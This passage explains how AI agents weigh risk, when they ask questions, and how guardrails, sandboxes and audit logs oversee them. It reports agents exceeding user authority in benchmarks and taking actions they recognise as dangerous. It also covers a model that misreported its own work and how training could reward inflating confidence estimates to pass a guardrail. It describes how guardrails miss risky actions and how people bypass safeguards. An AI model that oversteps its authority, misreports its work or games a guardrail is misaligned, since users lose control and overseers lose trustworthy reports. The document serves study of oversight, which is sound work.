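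To measure this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a chosen point, without the agent having to ask. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The percentages in the table are shares of the number of actions the agent normally took with full instructions.

| When the agent got the missing information | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, data source | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, data source | SWE-Bench Pro, rules to follow |
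|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use outside tools, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. On the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, agents did much better with even the latest answers than with none, perhaps because code is usually easy to rewrite. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest case of clarification doing worse than none is for data sources on MCP-Atlas,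 where the score was 0.25 with clarification and 0.33 without, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the timing of the answer made little difference to success. The agents failed most of these tasks even with full instructions. However, the share of earlier actions that turned out to be unnecessary rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to about 22% when it came at 90%.

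Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask questions in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by MCP-Atlas, these first questions came late for questions about the goal, but the office tasks gave no clear sign that earlier questions would have helped. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded less often (3% against 11%). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less is better.

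A reasonable policy is for the agent to settle the goal and any firm rules before it starts, and to ask about data only after it has looked for the answer itself. It should also ask just before any step it can't undo, even late in the task, because the answer can still prevent that step.

### Training an agent to check selectively

If the reward subtracts a penalty for each check, training can teach an agent when to check. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each search subtracts 0.1. If a model is right 70% of the time from memory and 90% after searching, the search adds 0.2 to its expected reward before the penalty, so it should search. If it is right 85% of the time from memory, the search adds only 0.05, so it should answer straight away. When a question has no answer, another search only adds to the penalty, so the penalty also discourages the endless searching that *Over-Searching in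 Search-Augmented Large Language Models* describes.

Gul, Cardie and Goyal's *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models* (2025) connects this kind of training to declining to answer. Penalizing each search encourages a model to search mainly when it is unlikely to answer correctly from memory. If the search tool is then removed, the developer can treat an attempt to search as a sign that the model can't answer reliably.

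Training on successful attempts can go wrong when a guess happens to be right. Suppose a model answers a question from memory eight times and gets it right twice, for a reward of 1 each time. In eight other attempts, it searches before answering and gets it right seven times, for a reward of 0.9 each. The two lucky guesses have the highest rewards, so training on the best attempts would teach the model to guess. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of models that work together, avoids this by first choosing the sequence of actions with the highest average reward and then training on the best attempt that used it. Guessing earns 0.25 on average here and searching earns 0.79, so the model would be trained on an attempt that searched.

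A developer can keep a trained model responsive to changes in the penalty for checking or asking by varying that penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues trained models to adapt their use of clarifying questions to a stated penalty. But this may not be enough. Ding and colleagues also varied and stated the penalty, and the agent trained without estimates still tested first every time.

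### Supplying estimates or training

Supplying estimates in the prompt is the better starting point when prices change often, when the developer can't train the model, or when there are too few past tasks to train on. The model must reason before it acts, and the developer must have checked the estimates against outcomes. If the choice is as simple as the retrieval rule, a program can compare the two numbers and decide without the model.

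Training makes more sense when the agent will do the same kind of task thousands of times and a program can grade the results. In the file-reading task, training without estimates raised the reward by 0.030, estimates without training raised it by 0.011, and the two together raised it by 0.039. A developer who can do both should therefore include the estimates during training as well as afterwards. The developer should also compare the trained agent with one that follows a fixed rule, using the costs the agent will actually face. If running the code never costs more than two tests, an untrained agent that has the same estimates and always runs the code first would do about as well.

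## What the weighing costs in speed and autonomy

Estimating the risk of an action uses tokens and time, just as checking a file or asking the user does. If the agent then stops for approval, it also uses a person's attention. An agent can easily use more of these resources weighing its actions than it saves by avoiding mistakes.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard answer to when an agent should stop thinking and act in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated each piece of thinking as an action with its own cost and benefit. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a computation as the value of the information it provides minus its cost. The agent should keep thinking until no computation has a positive value, then act.

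Suppose an agent is 99% sure that each of two actions is right, and a right action gains $10. A review costs $0.52 and flags 90% of wrong actions and 1% of right ones. The first action edits a file, and undoing a bad edit costs $1. The second deletes files that have no backup, and a mistake costs $500.

| | Reversible edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act without a review | $9.89 | $4.90 |
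| Review first, then make the best choice | $9.89 | $9.30 |
| Value of the review after its cost | −$0.52 | +$3.88 |

When the reviewer objects, the chance that the action is wrong rises from 1% to about 48%. The edit is still worth making at those odds, so the agent should skip the review because it can't change the decision. For the deletion, an objection would make the action no longer worth taking, so the review is worthwhile.

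If the first review of the deletion finds nothing wrong, a second would be worth only about 36 cents, so the agent should stop after the first. In practice the second would be worth less, because the same model would probably repeat its mistakes. If a user whose time is worth $60 an hour is waiting, even the first review is worthwhile only if it takes less than about four minutes.

High stakes don't justify unlimited review, because the agent can always decline. Before subtracting the cost of running it, a perfect review is worth no more than the smaller of the expected gain, *pG*, and the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*. If the deletion put $100,000 at risk, the agent would decline by default, and a perfect review would be worth at most the expected gain of $9.90.

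An agent that judges one computation at a time can stop too soon, as can REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation to include the best thinking that could follow it, but calculating that value also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner with perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than one with none, because the second reaches the same answer with less computation. A reasoner that does a little metareasoning can do better than either.

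Training can build in some of this judgement. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model's reasoning for how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. They trained two small Llama models on science, common-sense, maths and logic questions. The models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens than with an earlier training method that rewarded only correct answers, and were slightly more accurate. They also shortened their reasoning more on questions they could answer without any. The reward doesn't measure damage, though, so it would teach an agent to think longer about hard questions but not about dangerous commands.

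### What estimates cost in practice

The bug-finding reviewer in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task, while the ordinary reviewer took 12.7 steps and cost $0.23. Each review covered a whole task, and an extra 29 cents per task is trivial if it keeps a bad patch out of a product. Reviewing every action in a 200-action run at $0.52 each, however, would cost $104.

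Delay can matter more than fees. Lin and colleagues timed DreamGuard and six other guardrails on four benchmarks. The table gives the average times and the results on Agent Security Bench.

| Guardrail | Seconds per check | Delay over 200 checks | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 | 5 seconds | 74% | 14% |
| TRACES | 0.08 | 16 seconds | 16% | 22% |
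| PolicyGuard | 0.09 | 18 seconds | 54% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.22 | 45 seconds | 16% | 0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.07 | 4 minutes | 25% | 2% |
| GuardAgent | 6.3 | 21 minutes | 46% | 4% |
| SafePred | 10.6 | 35 minutes | 38% | 1% |

The slow guardrails, which have a language model reason about each action, were no more accurate here. PolicyGuard caught more than GuardAgent, with fewer false alarms, in about a seventieth of the time. But on SafetyDrift, where harm builds up over several steps, GuardAgent caught 89% of unsafe runs and PolicyGuard caught 22%, and both raised false alarms on two thirds of the safe ones. All these results come from tests that DreamGuard's developers ran on competing guardrails.

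Guardrail timings leave out any checks the agent makes itself. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts reasoning, gathering evidence and verifying results as parts of the same delay. It also notes that these steps aren't always purely internal, since the agent may have to interact with the program to get an observation.

### Cheap filters first

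A tiered design runs a cheap test on every action and a full estimate only on the actions the test flags. If the test costs 1 cent, the full estimate costs 20 cents, and the test flags 8.5% of actions, the average cost is 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 cents per action instead of 20.

The coding agent Claude Code has a tiered check called auto mode, which replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

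1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that match narrow rules the user has set.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a separate Claude model. It first gives a one-token verdict and errs towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.

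The second tier turns the calculation for the reversible edit into a fixed rule. The third tier's quick verdict wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second look cut this to 0.4%.

The second look can only release blocked actions, so it also lets through some dangerous ones. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after the second look could be from about 8% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

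In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In terms of the expected-value formula, the classifier estimated the loss *L* well but overestimated *p*, the chance that the action served the user.

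OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, where the agent can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests.

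The Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of past requests that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the test cases differ and the Codex reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

A tier that uses little compute can also pass actions it should block. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test that used deliberately difficult prompts and varied how risky the environment was and how much an action could affect. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Among the 160 actions that belonged in the third tier, it still missed 70%, so the first two tiers explain only part of the problem. More than half of the actions in the test exceeded the agent's authority,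 which is very unlike ordinary work, but the results suggest that 17% may be optimistic when instructions are vague.

Meta's tiered system for reviewing code changes has much better reported figures. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), it reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code. But a system that accepts the changes it considers safe and leaves the risky ones to people should have a lower incident rate, even if it reviews code no better than they do.

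### Most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so most of the actions that even an accurate guardrail stops are harmless. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and a guardrail stops 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It stops nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the actions it stops are harmful. If just one action in 10,000 were harmful, that share would fall below 1%.

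The table keeps the 90% catch rate and varies the false-alarm rate. The last column is the chance that an agent gets through 200 harmless actions without a stop, if false alarms are independent.

| Harmless actions stopped | False alarms in 10,000 actions | Alarms that are real | 200 actions without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 18% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 82% |

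False alarms matter most in unattended work. If an agent must wait for a person after every stop, a 1% false-alarm rate per action means it will probably not finish an overnight job of 200 actions. It may stop after ten minutes and sit idle until the user checks in the morning. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on particular kinds of work, so some jobs would run smoothly while others would stop constantly.

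Both companies therefore let the agent continue after a denial. In auto mode, the classifier returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. A person has to step in only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, three stops in 10,000 actions, an agent would have about a 94% chance of completing 200 actions without waiting for anyone.

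A sandbox also raises the share of alarms that are correct. If all 10 harmful actions are among the 720 that would reach outside the sandbox, the first guardrail in the table catches nine of them and stops about seven harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms are correct. But the remaining harmless actions would probably be harder to judge than file searches, so the false-alarm rate might rise.

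How often a guardrail blocks actions doesn't show whether it is useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with about 26 harmless actions each would include a denial even if no action were dangerous.

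### How people respond to approval requests

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests in its first article on auto mode, and 97% in the later one. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to permission requests.

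Anthropic also tested how much attention people pay to permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers, told them they were in a coding study, and replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

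The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But even if people caught three times the 13.6% that the testers did, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

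If the guardrail in the 10,000-action example passes its alarms to a person instead of blocking the actions itself, and that person rejects 13.6% of the dangerous actions, the two together stop about one harmful action out of 10, compared with nine for the guardrail alone. People may look harder at a request that a guardrail has flagged, but they would have to look much harder to make up the difference.

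Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which has much the same effect. One employee had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

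### The dispute over autonomy

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make agents less safe as well as slower. At one minute each, the 720 requests in their snapshot would take someone 12 hours to answer. A user who tires of answering them may switch off every safeguard, including the useful ones. A guardrail that catches 90% of harmful actions catches only 67.5% overall if people bypass it in a quarter of sessions, which is less than a weaker guardrail that catches 80% but stays on.

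The evidence that annoyance causes people to switch off safeguards is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The increase could reflect growing trust as much as fatigue. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still supervising it, by watching instead of approving. Someone watching can interrupt a long job that is going wrong, but can't stop a deletion that takes a single command. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run for longer, which is a reason to want independent studies.

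The opposing argument is that a few stops cost very little compared with one severe loss. If a false alarm wastes $2 of someone's time, the 100 false alarms in the earlier example cost about $200, and the nine catches make up for that if each prevents more than about $22 of harm on average. Preventing the loss of one $100,000 database would offset 50,000 false alarms. Severe losses are a real possibility. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 machine instances and from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

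This argument is right about automatic stops but weaker for stops that depend on a person, because each extra request makes the next one less likely to get proper attention. That is a reason to ask rarely, at points where people do think about the answer, such as when they approve a plan or just before an irreversible step. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

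Others would put the effort into permissions and undo features instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its Codex reviewer, recommends first adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to always approve them. Developers might, for example, add a narrowly chosen folder for temporary files. Setting a permission once avoids having to make an estimate before every action it covers. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox handled 93% of actions without review. In the earlier example of deleting a storage volume, a 48-hour delay helped as much as making the model 67 times less likely to err.

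Permissions need upkeep, however. Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health calls maintaining lists of approved commands tedious, though a vendor's case study is likely to include problems that its product solves. A sandbox also leaves a gap in supervision, because the Codex reviewer doesn't review what an agent does inside it.

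A more basic limit is that an action can be permitted without being what the user wants. An agent allowed to email customers can still email the wrong one, and the message can't be unsent. Someone or something has to judge such actions one at a time.

Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. At $0.52 per review, reviewing all 10,000 would cost $5,200, while reviewing only those 80 would cost about $42. The saving depends on recognising the 80 in advance. Claude made the 0.8% estimate by looking at individual calls out of context, and reviewers of the public register of tools often disagreed about which calls anyone could undo. Sending a few hundred extra actions for review when in doubt is cheaper than missing one of the 80.

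## Testing whether the agent acts on its estimates

An agent can produce a careful estimate and then ignore it. Testing for this requires comparing the agent's estimates before each action with what it then did.

### Separating wrong estimates from wrong choices

An audit log should record, for each candidate action, the estimated success probability, the stakes (gain, loss and running cost), the agent's choice and the outcome. The program that runs the agent should write the log and save the estimate before the action runs.

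An auditor can then divide the agent's losses into two parts. Suppose an agent considers 100 clean-up actions in a sandbox. Each action saves 10 minutes if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong, so acting saves time on average only when the probability of success is above about 0.83.

| Estimate | Actions | Would succeed | Agent went ahead with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 48 | 60 (48 succeeded) | −120 minutes |
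| 0.70 | 40 | 20 | 16 (8 succeeded) | −320 minutes |

The agent lost 440 minutes. If it had followed its own estimates, it would have declined every action in the second row and lost only 120, so 320 minutes of the loss came from acting against them. The other 120 came from errors in the estimates. The actions rated 0.90 succeeded only 80% of the time, and with accurate estimates the agent would have declined those too.

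Recalibration can fix inaccurate estimates. If an agent doesn't act on its estimates, a developer can have a program compare the estimate with the threshold instead. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested chose rationally given their inflated estimates, so nearly all their losses would come from inaccurate estimates. The models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* that failed to combine their skills would also have losses from not acting on their estimates.

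### Four simple rules to beat

The auditor should also check whether the agent does better by weighing its estimates than by following rules that need little or no weighing. In the earlier example, an agent isn't sure which Sam should receive a message. Sending it to the right Sam is worth $10, and asking costs $2. Sending a contract to the wrong Sam costs $100, while sending a lunch menu to the wrong Sam costs $1. Suppose the agent handles 50 contracts and 50 lunch menus. It is 95% sure of the recipient for 25 of each and 70% sure for the other 25, and its estimates are accurate.

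| Rule | Expected total for 100 messages |
|---|---|
| Always act | −$59 |
| Always ask | $800 |
| Never ask (act or decline, whichever is worth more) | $516 |
| Act at 0.90 or above, otherwise ask | $749 |
| Choose the highest expected value each time | $836 |

Full weighing has the best result, but only by $36 over always asking. If each estimate costs more than 36 cents, the developer should drop the estimates and have the agent ask every time. This assumes the user reads every question carefully, which people often don't do when they face a long series of requests. The ranking also depends on the stakes. If every message were a lunch menu, always acting would slightly beat always asking, so an audit should repeat the comparison with different payoffs.

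### Varying the payoffs

An error in an agent's estimates can cancel out an error in how it acts on them. An agent that overestimates its chance of success by 10 points, but also requires a chance 10 points above the correct threshold before acting, makes the right choices until the payoffs change. An auditor can expose these errors by changing only the payoffs and keeping the task the same.

Suppose the agent gives a 0.90 probability that nobody needs a folder, and deleting it saves 10 minutes. If rebuilding the folder would take 10, 40, 90 or 200 minutes, the probability thresholds for deleting it are 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The agent should delete the folder in the first two settings and keep it in the last. If it deletes the folder every time, it is ignoring the stakes. The auditor should run each setting several times, asking for a new estimate each time. The estimate shouldn't change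 between settings, because whether anyone needs the folder doesn't depend on how long it would take to rebuild.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a version of this test on nine models. The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder presented each decision in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. A bet that wins *r* points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise has a positive expected score when the event's probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). Values of *r* ranged from 2 to 19, giving thresholds from 33% down to 5%.

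Each model's switching point was the degree of belief at which it was equally likely to choose either action. GPT-5.6 Terra's was close to the instructed threshold however the decision was presented, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models often switched at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

This is more encouraging than the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. But Smolin and Wilder's models made single decisions without tools, and they estimated the probability of events in the world rather than of their own success. The thresholds were also much lower than the 90% or more that a destructive command calls for. In theory, screening a patient at a 5% risk is the same as skipping the screening only when 95% sure the patient is healthy. A model might not treat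 the two alike, so a developer should still test the agent on its own actions.

The point at which the auditor asks for the estimate also matters. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An estimate from a separate conversation may therefore differ from the one behind the choice. If the auditor instead asks in the same conversation before the agent chooses, the estimate can influence the choice. An auditor can log estimates from the same run as the choice and leave the question out of some runs to see whether the choices change.

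*SudoBench* applies the same idea to permission. In each of its 135 pairs of scenarios, the prompt stays the same but the user's or the environment's authorisation changes, so the agent should comply in one scenario and refuse in the other.

### Probabilities that can't explain the choices

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR) derives two conditions that apply even when an auditor doesn't know what the model values and can't set the payoffs. If a model violates either condition, its stated probabilities can't be the beliefs of a rational agent acting on them, whatever that agent wants and however much it dislikes risk.

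The first condition is that, among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the true outcome must not help predict the model's choice. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.6 chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it. If it diagnoses the disease in 50 of the 60 sick patients but only 10 of the 40 healthy ones, it must have used information about who was sick that its 0.6 estimate left out.

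The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the choice between any two actions always shifts in the same direction. A model that diagnoses a disease more often at 0.7 than at 0.5, but less often at 0.9, breaks this condition. Both conditions allow for random errors, provided the errors don't depend on the case. With more than two actions, the second also assumes that a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

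Yamin and colleagues tested the conditions on four medical tasks. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a medical condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the medical condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the true diagnosis to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's choice. Ideally, it would not improve them.

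| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Crying child | 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Child with fever | 12.7% | 4.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

In a separate statistical test, all 16 combinations violated the first condition, but many of the violations were small. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning on every task. Some of the improvement could occur because a model treats certain patients differently for reasons unrelated to their risk. When Yamin and colleagues controlled for the patients' recorded details, the improvement usually shrank but remained statistically significant in 12 combinations.

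The models nearly always met the second condition when choosing between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out. When a choice involved deferring, they violated it in 8 of the 16 combinations, though GPT-5 with high reasoning never did. This is a concern for agents because their most common choice is whether to act or defer.

These tests can rule out that a stated probability is the one behind the agent's choices, but they can't confirm it. A model that chooses at random and reports random probabilities passes the first test. So does a model that deliberately adds 0.2 to each of its real estimates (as long as none goes above 1). That model also passes the second test, because the inflated numbers contain the same information as the real estimates and keep them in the same order.

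### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

A model may also take an action that it can identify as dangerous. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with three tests. The tests started from 328 runs with ToolEmu's simulated tools in which an agent had done something risky.

1. In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary and said whether the action was risky. In one summary, the user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.
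2. In the identification test, it read the full record of the run and answered the same question.
3. In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky step. It passed only if another model gave its next actions the top safety score.

The table gives pass rates for five of the models. The last two columns show the execution test again, first with safety guidelines in the prompt and then with the remedy Tang and colleagues propose.

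| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

More capable models were no better at acting safely on the risks they recognised. But the tests probably exaggerate the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. The first two tests contain only risky cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The summaries also tend to point out the mistake. The execution test, by contrast, uses only situations where an agent had already gone wrong, and any score below perfect counts as a failure.

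The remedy uses a verifier, another copy of the same model, to check each proposed action. If the verifier objects that the action is dangerous, the agent tries again. Before this check, a separate model call summarises the situation in general terms, because the models recognised dangers best in summaries. In one case, an agent was about to send someone's financial data. The verifier questioned the date range when it had no summary, but with one it detected that the user hadn't agreed to share the data.

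Tang and colleagues tested the verifier on eight models. The average pass rate on the execution test was 14% with an ordinary prompt, 45% with safety guidelines and 69% with the verifier. The guidelines alone achieved more than half of the improvement, at a much lower cost. Helpfulness was about the same with the verifier as with the guidelines.

Newer models have replaced all of these. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o in later ToolEmu tests by Bonagiri and colleagues. Newer agents may therefore avoid more dangers, but those tests didn't measure whether the models recognised the dangers they failed to avoid.

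### Exceeding the user's authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related failure, in which an agent does something the user never authorised. They collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 simulated tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum is allowed to read the forum but not to post from the user's account.

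Zhang and colleagues ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, using two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% compared with 19.3%).

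The 19.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because every task derives from a case in which an agent had overstepped and includes some pressure to do so again, such as a vague instruction or a forged approval. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in the sandbox. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on each task's list and stopped runs after 35 turns, so they may have missed some overstepping.

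Estimating the chance of completing the task would have prevented almost none of this. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so an agent that correctly predicted its chance of completion would have gone ahead. Combinations with higher completion rates also didn't overstep any less.

Estimating the damage could have prevented more of the runs that exceeded the user's authority, because about 63% of them were on tasks where overstepping directly caused harm, such as leaking private data or losing money. The other 37% were on tasks where it caused no such harm. For example, an agent might archive some unimportant emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. The loss *L* is then close to zero and so is the threshold, so an agent that calculates the expected value will archive them. To prevent this, the developer has to set a penalty for exceeding instructions or forbid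 it outright.

The agents don't currently seem to weigh damage much. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more useful estimate is the probability that the user wants this particular action, and the agent can improve that estimate by asking. Agents that asked the user something before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but asking may not have caused it. The simulated user was also told to refuse every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person might approve some.

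OpenAI has held back a model partly because of this problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between making it persistent and keeping it within its limits. In some tests, the model also misreported what it had done, which is a good reason to keep an agent's audit log separate from the agent's own account.

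### Declined actions have no outcome

A log from real use shows outcomes only for the actions the agent took. If the agent declines hundreds of harmless actions because it underrates them, those mistakes don't affect its measured calibration. The log can also make an agent look more overconfident than it is. Even if the agent's errors cancel out across all actions, many of the estimates that pass a high threshold will be too high, so the actions it takes will succeed less often than it predicted.

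An auditor can remedy this by running a random sample of the declined actions in a sandbox. Suppose an agent declines 100 actions, and the auditor runs 20 of them and 14 succeed. The best estimate is then that 70 of the 100 would have succeeded. If the threshold for acting was 0.50, the agent was too cautious. If it was 0.83, the agent was probably right to decline them on average, but with only 20 trials the true success rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

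Barkan and colleagues avoided the problem in their contract experiment because they could determine separately whether a model could solve each task. Their AUROC figures therefore also cover the declined contracts. An auditor usually can't do this for actions that affect the outside world. For example, a sandbox copy of a database doesn't include the customers who depend on it.

### Rewards for overstating the chance of success

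If an agent may act only when its own estimate of success is high enough, training can teach it to inflate that estimate. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that the agent gives less than a 0.83 chance of success, and training awards one point for each finished task. If the real chance is 0.6, an agent that reports it honestly is blocked and earns nothing, while an agent that claims 0.83 earns 0.6 points on average.

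Adding a penalty for inaccurate estimates may not be enough. Suppose the penalty is *w* times the squared error. A blocked action has no outcome, so the honest agent pays no penalty but still earns nothing. The agent that claims 0.83 has an expected squared error of

0.6 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.83 − 0)² ≈ 0.29

so overstating pays unless *w* is greater than about 2. If the real chance is 0.8, *w* has to be about 5. A penalty that large could make accurate estimates matter more to the agent than doing the work.

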